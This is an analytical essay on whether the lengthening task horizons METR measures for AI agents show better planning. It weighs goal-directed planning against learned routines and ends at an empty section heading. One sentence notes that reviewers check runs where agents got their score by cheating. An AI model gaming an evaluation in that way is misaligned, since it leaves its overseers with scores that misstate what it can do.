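# What the growing length of tasks AI agents complete shows about their capacity to plan

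## How task horizons are measured and why they are read as evidence of planning

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Software called a scaffold gives the model context, carries out its tool calls, and may also store plans or prompt the model for them. Philosophers use "agent" more strictly, for something that acts intentionally, and the engineering usage leaves open whether a looping language model meets that standard.

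Since 2025 the best-known measure of AI agents has been the task horizon, devised by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's 50% task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do it. The horizon was about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and a little under two hours for its o3 of 2025. If press accounts of METR's newest figures are right, it is roughly a human working week for the best agents of late 2026.

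People often read the growing length of tasks AI agents complete as evidence that the agents are getting better at planning. A person can hardly spend a week on a software project without deciding what to do first, keeping track of unfinished goals and changing course when something breaks, so people may assume that a machine that finishes the project has the same abilities. Whether the measurements support that conclusion depends on how METR makes them.

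### Tasks, human times and runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on 170 tasks that a computer can score. Sixty-six are single steps of software work that take a professional between one and thirty seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to thirty hours. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning engineering problems, each rated at eight hours.

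In one of the shortest tasks, which takes three seconds, the agent must identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets example files in two data formats and must infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks starts from a working program that tests trades against past data. The agent must make the program about thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, without breaking any of its functions. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

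The human times come from more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow worker raises less than an ordinary average. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the failures do not count toward the ratings. In a note that METR published nine months after the paper, one of its main authors explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, and that treating each failure as proof of a longer task would have raised the ratings. The team had no timed attempts for 21 tasks and estimated their length.

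The workers also came to each task cold. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts its current figures, a two-hour task is best understood as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours; somebody who already knew the project would be quicker. (How well human time captures what a task demands is a harder matter.)

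Then the agents try the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. In the 2025 paper, each agent made about eight attempts at each task. METR now runs six attempts per task, or about a thousand runs for a new model. Before the main test, METR staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small, separate set of tasks. Afterwards, reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating, since how those runs are treated can change the result. Because each model runs in a scaffold, its horizon measures the two together. *METR Time Horizons*, a guide to the data by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that most models in the original study used METR's own general-purpose scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

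### From success rates to a horizon

Each task now has a human time *t*, and each agent has a success rate on it. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve through these points for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task of length *t*, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit yields two numbers per agent, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% task horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It follows that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by the same factor, 2^β.

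An agent might have a 50% task horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon (the length of task it completes four times in five) of twelve minutes, a fifth as long. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so 5^β = 4 and β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. On a four-hour task, this agent's odds of success are (1/4)^0.86, or about 0.30, which is a 23% chance. Its chance is about 36% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. The factor of five is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between roughly 0.77 and 1.

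An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp change at the horizon. The one-hour agent in the example completes one eight-hour task in seven and fails nearly one ten-minute task in five, so Epoch AI's description of the horizon as the longest task a model can complete is misleading. The curve also averages over very different tasks. METR examined how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on around a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore depends partly on which tasks suit the agent, and only partly on luck or slips within a task.

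Describing each agent with only two numbers is restrictive. The 80% horizon is read off the same curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. According to METR's note, an agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent improves on the hardest tasks, because the whole curve flattens. The method also cannot measure very high reliability. In the worked example, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about 17 seconds, but there is no reason to believe that figure. By the note's estimate, a real 99% figure would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, every agent would have a 99% horizon of zero.

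A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. METR says explicitly that it is not the time an agent can work on its own, which is the most common misreading. On tasks they complete, agents typically finish several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent could also run unattended for thirty hours on work that a person would finish in one, without raising its horizon. This is a first reason for caution in treating horizons as evidence of planning. A task that takes a person eight hours of false starts and reading may take the agent a fairly short series of steps, and the human time doesn't measure how many steps the agent had to keep in order.

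### The trend and the latest figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. They trusted this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. Tasks with the same human rating vary widely in difficulty for models, so a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon but barely changes the growth rate. If the trend continued, it would reach one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

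Growth then sped up, or had already been faster than earlier estimates showed. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and the doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Estimates for individual models became very imprecise. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. She still did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks, the human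 completion times for many of those are guesses, and the agents were close to solving everything in it.

METR conceded the point in May. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That was the ceiling of the 1.1 suite, and the next round of measurement needed harder material. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's next round on 20 November; the full title adds that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". For the headline numbers there are press accounts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report in The Information that recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among them, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length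 keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is third-hand, and a week is a round figure, so it is safer as an order of magnitude than as a measurement. (Press accounts of the update also credit the original chart with a four-month doubling. The 2025 paper's figure was seven.)

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November round also included open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that pass a check, has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. It is much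 harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

Agents have shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curve rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16.

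This estimate is rough, because two points fix a two-parameter curve exactly and the 80% figure lies well outside them. But it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, which puts the 80% horizon at around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Some of his larger ratios, such as a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, deserve more caution because they compare the company's data with horizons extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured by METR. An hour in the company data also isn't equivalent to an hour on METR's chart. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

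Still, the trend looks solid. On software tasks that a computer can score, agents now complete work that would take a person far longer than what they could complete a year or two ago, and even OpenAI's less flattering figures show the same trend.

### The step from long tasks to planning

METR's idea of a task makes task length look like evidence of planning. It wants a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. METR's standard example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Long tasks of this kind seem to require what people mean by planning: choosing an action because it helps bring about some further result, keeping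 an intermediate aim until it is reached, and noticing when a step has failed.

Spelled out, the inference from task horizons to planning has three premises.

1. AI agents complete ever longer tasks.
2. They could do so only by planning better.
3. The planning they show in this way is what theories of agency mean by the word.

Reading longer horizons as evidence of planning depends mostly on the claim that only better planning could explain the growth, which the measurements do not establish. A horizon is a fitted summary of passes and failures and does not record how an agent reached a pass. Kwa and colleagues, who read a sample of transcripts, attributed the increase mainly to greater reliability, ability to adapt to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is part of planning on most accounts, and some of the reasoning may be, but reliability and skill with tools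 need not be. An agent that makes fewer execution errors at each step will get further through a long task even if it chooses its steps no better than before.

Differences between domains also make it hard to use the horizon as a gauge of planning. According to METR's note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models see poorly, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The coffee result doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 can plan only two minutes ahead, because the short horizon has other causes. Since factors such as poor vision can shorten a horizon, a long one can also result from something other than planning ability.

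One possible explanation is practice. The note's author observes that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. METR designs its tasks to be gradable, so training could have given the models a large stock of routines for familiar situations, which an agent can carry out without working out where they lead. A person who has set up the same kind of server two hundred times works in much the same way. An agent using such a routine would pass the task, and the task's length would still be measured by the time a human needs to complete it.

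Someone could also grant that the agents plan, in the engineer's sense of picking steps that serve a goal, and still reject the claim about theories of agency, because some philosophers require more of planning. For Michael Bratman, whose work on intention is the main source of the idea of planning agency, to plan is to settle now what one will do later, in a way that constrains further deliberation. A person who has decided to fly on Tuesday, for example, stops weighing the train and starts thinking about how to reach the airport. An agent could score well on METR's suite by choosing sensibly at every step without settling anything in advance, and it would have the same 50% horizon as an equally successful agent that planned in Bratman's sense.

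## Planning and the execution of learned routines

An agent's task horizon does not distinguish planning from the execution of learned routines. Telling them apart takes a definition of planning, and researchers' definitions differ considerably in how much they require.

### What counts as planning

The least demanding sense of planning comes from classical planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a stated goal. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) use it to check what language models produce. They define a planning task as having five parts: the possible states of a small world, the available actions, a function that gives the state an action leads to if the action is possible, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a list of actions. It is executable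 if each action is possible in the state produced by the earlier ones, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

Suppose two servers can each hold at most three blocks of data. Server X holds p, q and r, server Y holds only s, and the goal is to swap p and s. Moving p to Y and then s to X is a valid plan. The reverse order is not, because X would have no room for s.

A computer can check whether a plan is valid without any judgment, which makes the definition good for testing. But validity doesn't show how the plan was produced. Someone who copies the two moves out of a manual has produced a valid plan, and a careful thinker with outdated information about the servers may well produce an invalid one.

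In a stronger sense, planning concerns how an agent chooses. In means-end reasoning, the agent takes an action because it helps bring about a further result the agent wants. To do this, the agent has to represent what the action would lead to and how good that result would be, and base its choice on both. The agent's lookahead is how far into the future those consequences reach. It can be very short, as when a person who fetches a chair to change a light bulb looks two or three steps ahead.

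Stronger again is planning that goes on during the action. The agent forms intermediate aims, keeps each in force until it reaches the aim or has reason to drop it (subgoal maintenance), and changes course when a step fails (error recovery). A family renovating a kitchen may have to remember for six weeks that the wiring needs a certificate, with nothing in the kitchen to remind them, and then forget about it if they decide to sell the house as it stands. (Planning in Bratman's sense asks for still more.)

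Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also have a version of this, called planning-by-acting. They separate epistemic actions, which inspect the world, from ontic actions, which change it. They prove that acting step by step is never harder than writing out the whole plan beforehand, as long as the agent can make enough calls, because it could always fetch the task description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. So if a system does well when writing out whole plans but badly when acting step by step, the extra failures come from the agent, not the task.

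### Habits and the devaluation test

A learned routine is a sequence of actions that training has tied to a kind of situation, and that a system carries out without working out what it will lead to. Psychologists who study animal learning have for decades drawn nearly the same contrast, between goal-directed and habitual control. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in whether it still causes its outcome and in what that outcome is worth. *Actions and Habits* (2018) describes such actions as the result of practical inference from a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. It classes behaviour that fails either requirement as habit.

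The standard test is outcome devaluation, which the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed in the early 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill. Afterwards the rat can press the lever again, but no food comes. If the rat presses because it expects food and wants it, it should now press less. If the sight of the lever simply triggers the pressing, the rat should press as much as before.

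Researchers withhold the food in the last phase because a rat that still received the spoiled food after pressing could learn from it that pressing is a bad idea. Even a rat acting purely from habit would then stop after a while. Balleine and Dezfouli note that heavily trained rats do stop quickly when pressing still delivers the spoiled food. The test therefore has to measure the first responses after the change, before the rat gets any new feedback.

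Adams, who worked with Dickinson, gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After devaluation, only the first group pressed less, although both groups moved in much the same way and found the food equally unpleasant. Other researchers have since found the same effect of overtraining in people. But when Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to choose between responses that earned different foods, the rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Similarly, heavy training on coding tasks makes it likely that AI agents have learned routines, but it doesn't prove that they rely only on routines.

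A companion test changes what the action does. *The three principles of action* describes a version in which pressing the lever now stops the food from coming, and a rat acting out of habit presses it anyway.

Passing these tests is better evidence of planning than failing them is of habit. A rat that keeps pressing may have forgotten which food made it ill, or may have trouble combining its belief and its desire. Balleine and Dezfouli complain that researchers too readily attribute such failures to habit, when the cause may be "a faulty goal-directed controller". Similarly, a language model may ignore a change of goal because the message about it is 200 pages back in its context, rather than because it is following a learned routine.

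### Stored values and forward search

Reinforcement learning has a more exact version of this contrast. Model-free methods learn which actions bring reward in which situations, while model-based methods learn what each action leads to and use that knowledge to look ahead. The philosopher Patrick Butlin gives an example of each in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022).

Q-learning, his model-free example, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After every action it shifts that number toward a better estimate, in proportion to the error

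R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Say a left turn leads to a door, and behind the door is a reward of 10. Take γ as 0.9, let each update correct half the error, and start all the values at zero. On the first trip the left turn earns nothing and its value stays at 0, while opening the door rises to 5. On the second trip the error for the left turn is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. After the third it is 4.5, on its way to 9. Credit has passed backwards from the door to the turn, and the system now turns left, though it has no record that turning left leads to a door.

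R-Max, the model-based example, keeps one table of which state is likely to follow each action and another of how much reward each state brings. Before acting, it calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

If the reward is then devalued, R-Max needs only one change to its reward table to make a different choice. The Q-learner still has a high value stored for the left turn, so it keeps turning left until, over several trips, the lower reward has propagated back to that value. Both systems originally turned left because of what was behind the door, but R-Max takes those consequences into account when it chooses, while the Q-learner's choice reflects their effect during training. This difference in timing seems the most useful way to distinguish a plan from a routine. It also shows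 that a learned routine needn't be blind or arbitrary, because training may have selected each step for its results.

Under Butlin's test, an artificial system is an agent in the philosophical sense if it learned its outputs through a process sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must have shaped the learning, and the process must work toward good results over a whole episode. An image classifier fails because its answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. The Q-learner and R-Max both pass. A program that searches for plans in a model its programmers supplied fails because it has learned nothing, so in Butlin's view planning is not enough for agency. Behaving like an agent is not enough either. A network trained to copy a Q-learner's every move would behave the same way, but the instrumental reasons would be in the history of its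 training data and not in its own learning.

On these grounds he denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents, but he noted that developers sometimes train them further with rewards. Developers of coding agents now do this on tasks with many steps, where each output changes what the model sees next, so today's agents plausibly meet his condition. Meeting it would not show that they plan. A claim in Butlin (2023), *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, is closer to planning: systems that search forward through a model of their environment can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, similarly reserves a high level of goal-directedness for systems that represent how valuable outcomes are separately from which outcomes their actions lead to.

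The psychologists' distinction and the engineers' do not match perfectly. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the usual mapping needs revising. For example, experimenters define habits as responses that are independent of reward, as Collingwood (2025) puts it in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, whereas everything a Q-learner does depends on the rewards it has had. The mismatch is tolerable here because neither a habit in the strict sense nor a stored value involves working out, at the time, where the action leads.

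### Cases near the line

Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the digger wasp *Sphex* famous among cognitive scientists, and she is now the stock example of mindless routine. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) went back to the experiments and found that the results had always been equivocal. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. According to World Wide Words' *Sphexish*, a naturalist moved the cricket a little way off while she was below, and she fetched it back to the entrance and went in to check again. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he could make a wasp do this up to forty times, but endless repetition is not the normal outcome.

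So the wasp is a poor emblem, but the better evidence doesn't show that she plans. *Ammophila pubescens*, another digger wasp, reopens her burrow two or three days after laying an egg. According to *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, she then brings more caterpillars, waits, abandons the nest, or clears it out and starts again, depending on what she finds, and she may have up to nine burrows to look after. This behavior is flexible and spans many days, but a routine can have branches. If evolution has supplied a response to each thing she is likely to find, she doesn't need to know where any response leads. A routine can also use memory. In *Induced parental care in a poison frog*, tadpoles on a frog's back set off a stereotyped sequence in which it heads for a pool, inspects it, drops them off and finds its way home, relying throughout on a long-term memory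 of the terrain.

A cook can follow a recipe without planning ahead, because whoever wrote it already did the planning. That is enough until an ingredient is missing. If there is no butter, a cook who knows what it is for can use oil instead if the dish allows it, but one who knows only the recipe is stuck. An agent that follows a list of steps from its scaffold is in the same position, and if it succeeds, some of the credit for planning belongs to whoever wrote the list.

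Chess endgame tables are a purer case of execution without planning. For every position with only a few pieces left, such a table gives a best move, computed in advance by working backwards from finished games. Some forced wins in the seven-piece tables take more than 500 moves, and a program that reads its moves from the table will play them perfectly against any defence without looking ahead during play. But if the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, the program would need a new table. A person following a three-step plan to fetch a chair and reach a light bulb would adapt more easily to a new goal.

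Length is therefore a poor guide to planning in both directions, and that goes for the length of the tasks on METR's chart too.

An expert programmer who no longer deliberates is harder to classify. She sees a familiar error and types the repair before she could have explained it. Her typing looks like habit by the standard of the devaluation test, but she stops if she learns that the company is deleting the whole module that afternoon. Her behavior fits Balleine and Dezfouli's proposal that goal-directed control selects habits as means to its goals, and that a habit is a chunk of actions that, once selected, runs to completion without any evaluation of the individual steps.

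They tested this on people with a two-stage gambling task. A first choice usually led to one of two slot machines and occasionally to the other, and the player then chose one of the machine's two arms. The sensible choice of arm depends on which machine has come up. But after a win, players who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat the arm, even when chance had put them at the other machine. They were also faster when they did this, taking under 379 milliseconds against more than 437 when the second choice was not part of a sequence. The same players adjusted their first choices as the value of the machines changed. So within a couple of seconds, one person can plan a first choice and run the pair of choices as a routine. A coding agent may likewise choose its overall approach by its consequences and run individual commands as learned sequences, or the other way round.

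The programmer may also have a routine for making plans. She might start every repair with the same list: reproduce the fault, write a test that fails, change the code, run all the tests. Training could give a language model the same habit, and a scaffold can prompt for it. The plans are no less real because the habit is learned. R-Max runs the same calculation before every move, and its choices still depend on where the moves lead. The test is whether the items on the list depend on the particular job and whether the agent's later actions depend on the list. If the list is the same for every job, or the agent ignores it, it is closer to a recitation. Many real lists will fall in between, with a learned outline and a few items worked out on the spot. There may be no fact about whether these are plans or recitations, but one can still ask how much the choice of steps depended on consequences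 considered at the time.

### Signs that separate planners from routine-followers

A single success is weak evidence that an agent planned, since a learned routine may produce the same result as easily. Altering the task and observing what the agent does next reveals more. Five alterations are especially useful, though each can mislead in its own way.

Changing the goal partway through a task is the general form of the devaluation test. An agent that is planning changes course as soon as it learns that the result is no longer wanted, whereas one following a routine finishes the job. With a language model, it would be more telling to let the agent discover the change while working than to send it a new instruction, because training may have taught it a response to such instructions. For example, an agent speeding up a script might find a log entry showing that last month the company switched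 off the only service that used it. The test is whether the agent keeps optimising the script.

If a tester replaces every name in a task with an arbitrary one, the task's structure stays the same and any valid plan still works once its names are replaced too, but routines tied to the familiar names should fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' plans failed especially often after such a renaming. A drop in performance is not conclusive by itself, because names also carry legitimate information. People would also find a kitchen renovation harder to plan if "cable" and "plaster" became nonsense words. A system that does about as well as before, however, can't have been relying on the names.

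A system that works out where its steps lead has a chance of noticing that a goal is impossible, while one that follows a learned routine simply produces the usual steps. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore made ten of their fifty tasks unsolvable, and the language models rarely noticed. The researchers also counted how often a system declared a solvable task impossible, since one that always gave up would otherwise get full marks on the unsolvable tasks. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss an impossibility that shows up much later, so failure on these tasks may mean only that the search was too shallow.

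Routines cover sequences that training has rewarded, while a planner that knows what each step does can combine steps in an order it has never tried. The psychologist Edward Tolman showed something like this in rats that had already explored a maze. After he fed a rat in one of the maze's boxes, it immediately ran there faster and with fewer wrong turns, without further training. Behaviourists replied that small responses such as chewing and licking could link into a chain that guided the rat in place of a goal, an explanation that Balleine and Dezfouli say has gone out of favour. But people still worry that learned associations can be mistaken for planning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated two well-known studies, one of orangutans and bonobos and one of ravens, with a model that only learns values for behaviours and situations. The model reproduced the main patterns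 that people had taken for planning. Large language models are harder still to judge, because nobody outside the company that trained one can check whether a combination is new to it. Ten known steps make 10,000 possible sequences of four, which is too many for a person to have practised but may not be too many for a model.

One way to test for planning is to block a step in the task. A planner looks for another way to the same result, keeps the parts of the plan that the obstacle doesn't affect, and gives up if no way is left. The *Sphex* wasp of legend, which follows a fixed routine, starts again from the beginning. Real routines are more flexible. Many agents will have learned to retry a failed command or install a missing package, which looks like recovery but need not involve any thought about the goal. The test should therefore use an obstacle that training is unlikely to have included.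 It also helps if the workaround has an immediate drawback and a benefit only several steps later, because a fallback that helps at once is the easiest kind to learn by rote.

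## What a longer task demands

Longer task horizons would be good evidence of better planning if longer tasks needed more planning. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a task can take longer for several reasons. It may have more steps, or harder ones. The person may have to look up things they don't know, or spend time reading the instructions and getting the tools to work. An early choice may also limit later options, so that the person has to think ahead or redo work.

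A longer task directly requires planning only when its early and late choices depend on each other. A person who never thinks past the next step can still finish a task that is long because it has many steps or a thick manual. A harder step may involve some planning, as choosing a good chess move does, but it may instead require rare knowledge or close observation.

### Two eight-hour tasks

A program might have sixteen unrelated faults that each take a skilled person half an hour to find and repair, for a total of eight hours. An agent that repairs any one fault 95% of the time will repair all sixteen 0.95^16, or 44%, of the time. If training makes it slightly more careful, so that it repairs each fault 98% of the time, it will repair all sixteen 72% of the time. If it does equally well on other eight-hour tasks, and its success rate falls with length as steeply as in the earlier worked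 example (β of about 0.86), METR's formula gives it a 50% horizon of about six hours before the extra training and 24 hours after. The horizon has quadrupled even though the agent plans no more than it did before, and it may not plan at all.

The second job is to build a store for trading records that answers queries quickly. Four designs look reasonable, but only one stays fast with the full set of records, which the builder loads in the seventh hour. If an agent picks a design by habit and does no better than chance, it passes at most a quarter of the time, however carefully it writes the code. It can do better by first estimating how fast each design will be with the full set and choosing accordingly, which is means-end reasoning that looks most of a working day ahead.

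The agent could also pass by building the first design and starting over with another if it fails. If its code is sound, it passes half the time with room for two full attempts and always passes with room for four. People rarely work like this because each attempt takes them a day, but agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. So the design job tests lookahead only if a wrong choice is hard to recover from.

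METR requires each task to be a coherent unit of work, which should keep the sixteen faults from appearing in its suite as a single task. But even in its standard example, a debugging job in which each repair exposes a new fault, an agent doesn't have to foresee the fifth fault to repair the first. It could do much of the job by responding well to each fault as it appears, which takes memory and error recovery but not much lookahead.

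An agent's step count is no better a guide to what a task demands. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that no single count defines a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. On Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, a run can exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) even though the decisions are simple. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into one of eighty steps, so a run may be long only because the agent made mistakes.

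### Where the human hours go

Some of the human time on METR's chart is overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to fifteen minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. A model trained on the documentation has little need to do this.

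Background knowledge makes a larger difference, as the gap between outside contractors and maintainers on METR's own code suggests. Kwa and colleagues also gave three models the same handful of issues. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. The models failed it in all of about thirty attempts, which is less surprising if it counts as an hour and a half of work than if it counts as a five-minute task. Overall, the models' results fitted the contractors' times better, though a handful of issues can't settle much.

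The contractors and the models also got stuck on different things. Contractors often did not know the tools and had to ask what one was for, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. A contractor's extra hour went partly on learning things a model already knows, so it would be a mistake to count that hour as planning the model must have done. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on why task horizons reveal little about automation, gives a starker example: AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

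In one experiment, changes that made a task take humans longer also made it easier for an AI model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of research papers, replaced the folder and file names with meaningless ones, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. The human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report by the name in the instructions, which differed slightly from the name in the file, found nothing and guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through everything.

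That is a single task, and over the whole suite human time does predict which tasks are hard for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the models' passes and failures, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between two and thirty minutes. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Overhead might explain part of the flat stretch, since reading the task and submitting an answer take up so much of a ten-minute task, but nobody seems to have tested this. Today's best models are well past the flat stretch,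 so the finding does little to undermine their horizons.

### When length stops predicting success

Outside METR's software tasks, the link between time and difficulty is less dependable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same approach to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons at the time were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, contest mathematics and programming, but far shorter for visual computer use, where an agent works a computer through its screen. The makers of OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't fully explain the short horizons, however, because horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at it.

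A newer version of the benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has much longer tasks, some of which take people more than two hours. In the longest group, 76% of tasks were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those under 30 minutes. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success depended less on task length, because even short tasks made demands on perception and interaction.

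A model's long horizon on video questions doesn't show that it can plan for that long. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If its success kept falling at that rate, it would reach 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or more than sixteen hours. METR suspects that the number of basic steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video, since a question about a long film may depend on only two or three moments.

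The results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, are more puzzling. A job's price did not predict whether o1 would succeed, though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would spend on the job. METR's note on the measure's limits leaves this result unexplained. Price may be a poor proxy for time, since clients also pay more for urgent or unpleasant work.

METR does not treat a time horizon as meaningful for a benchmark if doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models. On METR's software tasks, a doubling raises those odds by roughly 80%. Length also predicted success well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, which METR attributes to the hard problems being harder in ways other than length. If so, human time is a useful measure of difficulty partly because it happens to rise with other kinds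 of difficulty, and it fails as a measure where it doesn't. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses thousands of workers' ratings of AI output on labor-market tasks, found that progress varied even between tasks of similar duration, possibly because the tasks had different structures. Nguyen and Fithian cite it as a case where human time predicts AI success poorly.

### Tasks that forgive mistakes

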